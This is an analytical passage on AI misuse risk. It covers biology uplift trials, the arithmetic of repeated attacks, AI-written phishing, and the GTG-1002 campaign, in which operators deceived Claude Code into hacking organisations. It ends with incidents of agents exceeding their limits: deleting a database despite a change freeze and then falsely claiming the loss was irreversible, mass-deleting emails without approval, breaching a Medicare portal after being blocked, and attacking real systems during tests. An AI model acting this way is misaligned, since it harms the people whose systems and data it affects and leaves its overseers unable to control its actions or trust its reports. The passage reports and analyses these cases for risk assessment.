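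In the eighth set, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the method, and the advantage of having a model disappeared, with scores of 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants who had the paper only needed to read the right literature, not search for it. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If their explanation is correct, a good part of the uplift on this kind of work comes from finding a stored plan for someone who wouldn't have found it. That would support the retrieval view and show how retrieval can be dangerous.

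The participants' checking helped less than one might expect. Although 83% of them tried to verify what the models told them, models working alone outscored the novices using them on many of the tests. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, while novices with models averaged 0.253, so the novices would have scored higher by copying that model's answers. People can sometimes improve on the models' work, since on the hardest general test people with models outscored every model working alone. But having the model propose and the person check works less well when the person is a novice, because checking takes knowledge that novices lack.

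A multiple-choice test may also understate this problem. A novice who trusts the model completely does well on the test, but in a laboratory that novice will order the wrong supplies whenever the model is wrong, and may take weeks to discover why nothing works.

### Trained biologists

The same system card describes a trial with people better equipped to check. Anthropic gave biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult piece of virology that other scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the whole procedure.

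Protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a group with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable.

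These groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview, 10 using Opus 4.6 and 6 using only the internet. Users of the older Opus 4.5 had produced better protocols than users of Opus 4.6, with 5.6 failures on average, but they had four days to use their hours and the later groups had three. A difference of one failure may therefore reflect the conditions of the trial more than the model, though a difference of 2.3 is more likely to be real.

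Compounding errors help explain how a large improvement can still leave everyone without a finished protocol. If the 18 points were independent and equally hard, an average of 6.6 failures would mean a 0.63 probability of passing each point and a 0.63¹⁸, or about 0.03%, chance of passing all of them. An average of 4.3 failures would raise that chance roughly 27-fold, but only to about 0.7%. Real failures cluster, so the exact figures mean little. But the calculation shows why a count of finished protocols would miss nearly all of the progress between the two models, and why success could start to appear quite suddenly if the average number of failures kept falling.

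Anthropic also had the model write protocols without a biologist, in five runs as an agent with extra tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as those biologists wrote with the model's help. In this small trial, the biologists' involvement made no detectable difference on the task. This gives some reason to doubt both that a model's knowledge is useful only when a competent person assembles it and that expert users will catch a model's mistakes.

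In another trial, ten biologists with similar training had up to 16 hours to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. The graders judged none of the plans to be both much improved by the model and likely to work. They noticed cases in which a participant proposed something unworkable and the model developed it at length without objecting, which is little help to someone who can't spot the mistake. Experts in the field, by contrast, could consistently produce scenarios that were largely feasible.

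### Public information and practised hands

In 2023, Noah Smith argued that a model could teach weapon-making no better than a search engine, which amounts to predicting that uplift is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues showed that this was wrong for written biology tasks by 2025, but nobody has refuted it for laboratory work. It is a mistake to dismiss uplift merely because the information is public, since the comparison groups in both trials also had the public internet. They lacked something that would find the relevant parts and fit them to their problem. Experts who tested Mythos Preview said it could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session.

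A better objection is that biology depends on skills nobody can learn from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and a demonstration probably teaches some techniques better than a description. Anthropic also stresses in the system card that having even a perfect protocol is far from being able to carry it out, because the work is difficult for experts too.

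But the laboratory results don't fit the usual version of this objection. More than half of the people without models succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected. Cell culture was supposed to be the task that novices couldn't learn without a teacher, because it depends on careful handling and on judging the health of cells by eye. The low completion rates came mainly from cloning and virus production. For cloning at least, a good part of the difficulty was in working out what to do, which better models could remove.

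Smith also hoped that a model's mistakes would cause people who relied on it to fail. There is some evidence of this. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than light users.

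Mistakes that waste time don't make a model protective unless they leave people worse off than they would have been with a search engine. The pooled laboratory estimate leans against that being the case, and the written tests contradict it outright. Zhang and colleagues found that people with models were somewhat better at judging their own answers. On answers they called completely certain, they scored about 45%, compared with about 35% for people without models. Both groups were badly overconfident, so the models' errors were a hazard, but people without models misled themselves at least as much.

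### Who gains most

Experts who tested Mythos Preview tended to agree that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may just be less able to spot its errors outside their own field. Hong and colleagues lean towards the opposite view, that trained users get more out of a model because they can ask precise questions and discard bad answers. Nobody seems to have tested trained biologists with and without models in a laboratory, so both views rest on written work and opinion.

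When uplift is measured as a ratio, the group with the greater uplift isn't necessarily the one that adds more danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous project from 0.1% to 0.4%, and a trained biologist's from 20% to 30%. The novice's uplift is 4 and the biologist's is only 1.5. But each biologist who tries adds 10 percentage points of risk and each novice adds 0.3, so it takes about 33 novices to add as much risk as one biologist. Which group adds more danger also depends on how many people in each want to do harm. There are far more novices than trained biologists, but hardly anyone knows how malicious intent is distributed.

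Experts are also likely to benefit earlier. A model that gets three steps out of four right is useful to someone who can fix the fourth, but a novice needs it to be right almost everywhere, or at least needs to know when it is wrong. A trial with novices may therefore be among the last places a growing danger shows up. A null result there is weak evidence about how much the same model would help a graduate student stuck on one problem.

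This matters more as the models improve. Participants in the laboratory trial got GPT-5 only in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a virology test that includes images, compared with 0.483 for Opus 4.6 and an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, on which Fable 5.1 had scored 52.6%.

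No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been completed and published. Test scores can't replace such a trial, because models were already beating experts on biology tests in mid-2025, yet forecasters who expected large gains in the laboratory were wrong. The null result may no longer hold, however. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of hands-on skill, which is the right thing to measure.

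### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the line between them corresponds closely to the difference between stored plans and new ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

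Anthropic (2026), in the model reports on its Transparency Hub, treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, and judges that it has not reached CB-2. When the company assessed Mythos Preview, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed CB-1, and it has been equally cautious with later models. This caution is reasonable, but it is not a finding that the models make amateurs dangerous. In the laboratory trial, the models of 2025 gave participants no clear advantage. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and about four in five studied a scientific or technical subject, so they were close to the people CB-1 describes.

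Anthropic gives the same CB-1 status to Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model for high-volume work. It based that decision only on automated tests, without human trials. The question of CB-1 status therefore now extends beyond the most expensive models.

The case that Opus 5.5 falls below the CB-2 threshold rests on outside experts' opinions of its scientific judgement. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. Anthropic says the model had not improved on the weaknesses that kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and the experts who tested Mythos Preview in the spring had reported much the same weaknesses. This is some evidence that models' ability to produce new ideas is limited and doesn't improve quickly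 with general progress. However, the evidence is a company's assessment of its own products, based on small panels over a period of months. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the CB-2 verdict "much less clear" than it had been for earlier models.

Even if the ceiling is real and permanent, so that no model ever produces a workable plan that people haven't already written down, almost nothing would change for CB-1, because somebody has already worked out how to make a known weapon. A model that could only find, combine and explain existing work would be limited by what people had published and by its user's skill. Limits on length and reliability wouldn't help much either, because the user can take the work a piece at a time and come back with questions. The remaining obstacles would be secrecy about the most dangerous details, control of materials, the need for practical skill, and the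 safeguards on the models themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with those safeguards, though developers have since added stronger ones.

A novelty ceiling would matter much more under CB-2, because people without expertise couldn't get a new weapon from a model that couldn't produce new ideas. But a team of experts can supply the ideas itself and use the model for everything else, and most of the work in a new project is routine. If a fraction r of the team's work is routine and a model makes that part s times as fast, the project takes (1 − r) + r/s of its original time. With r = 0.8 and s = 5, it takes 36% of the time, which makes the team nearly three times as fast even though the model has contributed no original ideas. The ceiling limits this speedup to a factor of five, however fast the routine work becomes, because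 the team still has to do the other fifth of the work itself.

The current wording of CB-2 excludes such a team. The threshold originally covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading many models already did this, by making such people more productive, and said it would probably revise the text. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, the revised version requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and in the Mythos 5.1 system card it describes the threshold as "functionally replacing rare expert talent".

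The narrower wording makes sense because a threshold that every useful research tool crosses can't guide decisions. But it covers only models that could do the experts' thinking for them, and much of the danger may come from models that only help experts who think for themselves. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, and in the next sentence wrote that, without its safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

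## Repeated attempts in place of reliability

A trained biologist makes up for a model's mistakes by correcting them, but an attacker may find it easier to just try again. If a fraud or a break-in only has to work once, a success rate too low to be useful in an employee can be enough.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

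P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 separate attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and 60 give about a 95% chance. At 1% per attempt, even odds take 69 attempts. Although errors compound over a long plan because every step has to work, an attacker who can keep trying needs only one attempt to succeed.

The formula holds for one target with a fixed p, and it can mislead if p is an average across targets. Suppose a system can never breach half of the companies in a group, and breaches each of the others on 10% of attempts. Its average success rate is 5%. If an attacker picks one company at random and tries 60 times, the chance of getting in is ½ × (1 − 0.9⁶⁰), or about 50%. Even 6,000 tries would hardly raise that chance, because repetition helps only when failures are random, and half of the companies are ones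 the system can never breach.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result for language models that answer the same question many times. When questions differ in difficulty, using the average success rate in the formula always gives too high a figure. As the number of tries grows, the share of questions solved approaches 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share the model never solves.

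In practice, a very small chance of success can stop an attacker as effectively as no chance at all, although *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that the two are different. If one try in ten thousand works, an attacker needs about 6,900 tries for an even chance of success, which may take more money or time than the attacker has. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that the chance of failing any single mathematics problem shrank exponentially with more tries, but the average improved much more slowly because a minority of problems had tiny success rates. This explained the gradual curves in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an earlier study of repeated sampling.

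An attacker who doesn't care which company it breaches can avoid this limit by trying many. If it makes one attempt at each of 60 companies picked at random from a large group, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the chance of at least one breach is back to 95%, with three breaches expected. Lasting inability therefore protects a particular target much better than it protects the group as a whole. That protection helps more against spy agencies, which usually want a particular target, than against thieves, who will usually take anyone's money.

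### When volume can replace reliability

Repeated attempts substitute for reliability if each attempt takes little effort or money, the attacker can recognise a success, and a failure neither alerts the defender nor uses up something scarce.

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. Halving the system's reliability doubles that average, which hardly matters when an attempt costs a few cents.

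Repeated attempts help more when the model can tell which one succeeded. Bay and Yearick show that as a model makes more attempts, it becomes more likely to produce a correct answer at least once, but the chance of picking that answer out by majority vote levels off. They write, "The bottleneck is recognizing a right answer, not generating one." In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit answers to a set of very hard expert questions. Success rose by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. Someone breaking into a computer gets this feedback automatically, because a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't.

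Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try has a probability d of ending the campaign because the defender notices and shuts the attacker out. If nothing else limits the number of tries, the chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that a failed try ends the campaign | Eventual success if p = 5% | Eventual success if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
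| 1% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 10% | 46% |
| 100% | 5% | 30% |

When nobody is watching, a poor attacker is about as likely as a fairly good one to succeed at least once, given enough attempts. Reliability matters again when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker, such as being caught or stopped. Limited reliability therefore protects people only to the extent that failures have such consequences.

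### Fraud

Phishing, in which a deceptive message gets someone to click a link or hand over a password, meets all the conditions fairly well. It also requires little planning, because the scheme is old and the model only has to tailor the message to the recipient.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested personalised emails on people and compared them with a control group of emails. 12% of recipients clicked on the control emails, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. Having a person review the AI's work raised the rate only to 56%, even though the study used models that newer ones have long since replaced.

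Someone who clicks a phishing link hasn't necessarily lost anything yet. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tracked 684 model-written emails at a large organisation through successive stages of the deception, and only 5.1% reached the last stage. At that rate, 60 emails have a 96% chance of at least one complete success. But success again varied widely around the average. With one kind of message, none of 216 model-written emails reached the last stage, while with another, 15 of 227 did. For human-written emails of the same two kinds, the figures were 1 of 228 and 12 of 225, so the choice of story mattered far more than who wrote it. Sending more emails with the less effective story would have achieved little.

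*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts people's susceptibility in controlled phishing simulations at roughly 9% to 20%. At 9%, an attacker needs only 32 recipients for a 95% chance of fooling at least one. The study's experiments tested AI agents that read email and decide what to trust, and under the worst instructions the researchers could find, the agents failed more than 97% of the time. Human recipients mostly err independently, but copies of an agent with the same instructions share the same weakness. A message that fools one copy will probably fool them all, so the attacker has little need to send many messages.

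Attempts are also cheap. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that a fully automated, personalised attack using a language model costs little more than sending the same message in bulk. Personalised messages work more often, so the model raises the chance that each attempt succeeds (p) while barely changing the cost per attempt (c).

A failed attempt can make later ones harder, because recipients report suspicious messages and the organisation can then block the sender and warn everyone else. This is a minor setback for a fraudster who targets strangers across the internet. It is more serious for an attacker using a hijacked account inside the organisation, because they may not be able to replace that account.

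Evidence from real crime is harder to interpret than these experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large-scale extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs under false pretences, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and sold it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists scams and fraud among seven areas of harm. These cases show that criminals use the models for such work, but they can't show how much fraud the models add, because a company sees only its own users and writes about only the ones it catches.

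### Weapons and seizures of power

Physical weapons meet almost none of the conditions. Each attempt to make one uses up materials and months of work, the purchases may attract attention, and an accident may kill the maker. The maker may not know whether the weapon works until using it. A seizure of power is even harder to repeat, because a failed coup exposes the plotters. In the table's terms, d is close to 100%, and the chance of eventual success is barely higher than the chance of success on the first attempt. A lasting limit on reliability would therefore give substantial protection here.

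But this protection is weaker for the work on a weapon that happens on a computer, where it is easy to try again. Repeated attempts there help only people who can tell a good design from a bad one, and the biology trials suggest that novices often can't.

Society also faces many attackers, even if each gets only one chance. If a thousand people each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that early failures don't alert the authorities, which they probably would.) The risk from mass-casualty weapons therefore depends on how many people try as well as how reliable their tools are.

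### The GTG-1002 campaign

Network intrusion falls between fraud and weapons. Tries are cheap and success is usually obvious, but a clumsy attempt can set off an alarm.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

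The operators chose the targets and deceived the model into thinking it was doing legitimate security testing. After that, they mostly made decisions at a few set points: whether to move from surveying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and what data to take. Between those points, the model surveyed systems, found weaknesses, broke in, explored the networks, sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, and kept records that would let another operator take over. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes.

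Much of the planning took place outside the model. The operators had built a software framework that tracked each attack's progress, moved it from phase to phase, and passed the model small tasks that each looked innocent. The report also says Claude broke larger jobs into tasks for other copies of itself, so the model did some of the planning too. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. He thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

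If "a handful" means four or five, the campaign got into about 15% of its targets. That success rate would be too low for most contract work, but 30 attempts at 15% each give a 99% chance of at least one success. Getting into one major technology company or government department may justify the whole effort for a spy agency.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made data up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of these errors are easy to catch, since anyone can test a password. But judging whether a stolen document is secret or already public takes a person who knows the subject, and running more copies of the model can't speed up that work.

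The volume of requests also exposed the campaign. At its peak the model was making several requests a second, and Anthropic, which supplied the model, says the sustained activity eventually led it to detect the campaign. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private machines has no supplier watching, although the targets may still notice.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security specialists were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained none of the digital traces that would let other organisations look for the same intruders, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing defences. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders could not tell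 which tasks AI had really sped up, how often it had made things up, or how often people had stepped in.

Others doubted Anthropic's account or the motive behind it. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that lobbied for them.

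Easterly's objection is the most important. Anthropic is the only source for the main facts, and without a record of failures nobody can work out how reliable the model was at any stage. The complaints about motive are harder to use, because a company can have a commercial reason to publish something true.

The doubts don't obviously support the view that harm requires reliable planning. If people and their framework did more of the work than Anthropic says, the campaign is weaker evidence that Claude can plan but a clearer example of a poor planner being useful to good ones. Beaumont's point is more serious, because if ordinary tools would have done just as well, the campaign is little evidence about the danger of AI either way. Klein's figure of ten people is the only public estimate of what the model added.

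Anthropic's later work somewhat supports the view that people still supplied the scarce part of the work. After studying 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk from low-risk attackers. Orchestration here means organising the models' work into a campaign, which is largely planning. In September 2026, CyberScoop reported Anthropic's claim that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. The two claims are consistent if technical skill has become widely available faster than the ability to organise a campaign.

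### A 32-step attack

Klein's framework builders did much of GTG-1002's planning in advance. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested how far models get without such help. It uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

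In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10.

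Ten attempts are too few to say that the newer version was twice as reliable. Succeeding in 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and succeeding in 6 out of 10 with a rate of about 26% to 88%. A second range, "Cooling Tower", is better evidence of a real improvement, because the earlier version couldn't complete it and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing "The Last Ones".

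All the attempts are on the same network, so the formula for repeated tries applies without the problem of mixed targets. A 30% success rate per try gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries, and a 60% rate gives a 94% chance in three.

An attempt on the range is fairly cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But cheap attempts don't help if a model can't finish the chain. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only up to step 11 before stalling, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Opus 4.6 hadn't finished the range either in AISI's April results.

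The ranges also leave out most of what makes failure a setback for an attacker. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alert has no consequences. Where researchers have added defenders, the results are mixed. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI defender kept an AI attacker from compromising any of 15 machines in one scenario. In another, the attacker still got in, but it needed three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that current systems leave warning signals when they face defences, and that their results vary a lot from run to run. A failed attack is worth repeating because results vary, though the warning signals may let defenders prevent another attempt.

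This limit still applies to the newest models. When the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model consistently exploited serious weaknesses across a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports that the model scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for its predecessor. This suggests that models have become much better at breaking in without becoming harder to detect.

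### Is this planning or persistence?

A sceptic about planning could argue that "The Last Ones" rewards persistence. Suppose each of the 32 steps offers ten options, of which one is right. A blind guess at the whole sequence would have one chance in 10³² of being right. But if the model can tell when a step has worked, and mistakes carry no penalty, it could finish without looking ahead by trying the options in turn, which would take about 176 tries on average.

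AISI, by contrast, says that each range requires "sustained planning and execution capability". But it also says that when a model stalls, the record doesn't show whether it lacked the technical skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The same doubt must apply to the successes, which presumably draw on both.

McFadyen and colleagues, who also work at AISI, provide some indirect evidence. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they compared one long run with ten shorter independent runs that together used the same amount of computing. If the models succeeded through blind persistence, restarting should have helped a lot. It added 19 and 28 percentage points on two sets of questions that models answer without tools, but only 3 to 6 points on the three benchmarks that involve long work with tools. Newer models generally gained less from restarts than older ones, and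 three of the newest did worse with them on a set of research-level mathematics problems. So on long tasks the models mostly benefited from continuing, for example by building on earlier results or learning from a failed approach.

They also found that newer models could solve more of 71 shorter cyber tasks and were more consistent on the ones they could solve. An attacker could have matched the gain in consistency, but not the wider range of solvable tasks, by repeating attempts with an older model.

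The ranges are therefore poor evidence that harm can happen without planning. Planning competence means producing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a model that gets through 32 dependent steps in three attempts out of ten has done that three times. It may have relied on a lot of local trial and error, but so do human intruders. The model lacked reliability, which an attacker can make up for with more attempts on an undefended network, but on a network where a mistake can end the attack, the attacker would need a better planner.

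## Reckless and erratic actions by agents

The operators of GTG-1002 wanted the break-ins that Claude carried out for them. Agents have also done damage their users didn't want, after being asked to tidy a mailbox or provide figures on health spending. If serious harm requires reliable planning, accidents like these should stay minor unless the agent plans well.

### Reckless, erratic or just mistaken

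An action is reckless if an agent takes it despite available signs that it is risky or not authorised. Such signs include an instruction, an error message, a server's refusal or a doubt in the agent's written reasoning. The definition depends only on the information the agent had, so it implies nothing about feelings or intentions. A mistake made without any such sign is a plain error. For example, an agent might delete the wrong file because two files have nearly the same name, which a careful person could also have done.

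Behaviour is erratic if it differs widely between repeated runs of the same task. Error-incoherence, the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between runs, measures this. An agent that ignores a warning every time is reckless without being erratic, and its owner will probably find out during testing, but an agent that ignores the warning once in 50 runs may pass every test and then fail in real use. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list "erratic competence" among the faults that can spread from one agent to the next when an organisation runs several together. They judged at the time that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that weren't capable enough, not from deceptive ones.

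An agent can act recklessly or erratically without having a goal of its own. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls unsanctioned actions of this kind "genie behavior," presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have chosen. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) applies the phrase to agents that were trying to do exactly what testers had told them to do.

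Suppose a user tells an agent to change nothing, and the agent deletes a database. The deletion was reckless if the instruction was still in the text the agent was working from. If the surrounding software had dropped the instruction to save space, the agent had no warning to ignore, and the deletion was a plain error by the system as a whole. One deletion can't show whether the agent is erratic. Somebody would have to restore the database and run the task a few dozen more times to find out. The deletion would be evidence that the agent had a goal of its own only if it served some purpose other than the task, for example if the agent kept deleting data even when that made its work harder.

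### Two deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. By Lemkin's account, which he posted online as events unfolded, the agent then wrote that the deletion was irreversible. That was false, and he recovered the data. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model generates such explanations afterwards, in the same way as any other text, so they are poor evidence of what went wrong.

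Early in 2026, Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them in bulk instead, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. The agent had behaved well on a small test mailbox. She thought her real mailbox was so large that the software had condensed its earlier text and lost her instruction to wait. If she is right, the first deletions were an error. But anything the agent deleted after receiving her messages to stop counts as reckless, because those messages were new signs that she didn't want the emails deleted.

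Each deletion took a single command or one command repeated. The users had given both agents the access they needed. No limit on planning ability would have prevented either accident, and a better planner might have avoided them by working out what each deletion would affect.

Neither incident caused serious harm, since Lemkin recovered his data and Yue lost only some email. Both accounts rely on the users' own reports, and nobody reran either task to see how often the agent would do the same thing.

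### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails the government released in November. The portal rejected some of its requests too. The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

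The OpenAI agent that hacked a Medicare web portal acted recklessly because it continued after being refused access. "There were blocks which were clearly coming back," the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy called the impact "relatively minor". The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

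The breach doesn't seem to have taken much planning. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the released documents place it between about four and five in the morning, that the portal was an old system due for replacement, and that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry the breach was "not super-sophisticated". A limit on the length of the agent's plans probably wouldn't have stopped it, but a strict limit on novelty might have, because the agent had to find a weakness that nobody had pointed out to it.

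This case is especially informative because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. The other 2026 breaches with detailed public accounts happened during tests of hacking skill, where the task was to break into computers. This one began with a research question any student might ask, although the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

The incident also shows that the public record is probably incomplete. The Australian government's systems didn't detect the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted to know why. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without the email. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) had reported that another group of OpenAI agents took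 over a German wiki site, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story.

### Anthropic's three incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which this happened. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated machine to find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that hosted the exercises.

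The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. This was reckless because in all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

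Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it during the roughly one hour it was available. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one before it worked out that the target was real and stopped. Until then, its mistake was closer to a plain error, because its prompt described everything it could reach as simulated.

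Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic's description is fair for the research model's case but generous for Opus 4.7's. The company says its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

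The break-ins by Opus 4.7 and the research model relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so severe limits on planning ability would hardly have hindered them. Mythos 5 had to do more to publish its package. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for the number, then backed out and found another route. Sel and colleagues count backing out of dead ends as part of planning, and a model that couldn't do it would probably have given up.

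### The Hugging Face intrusion

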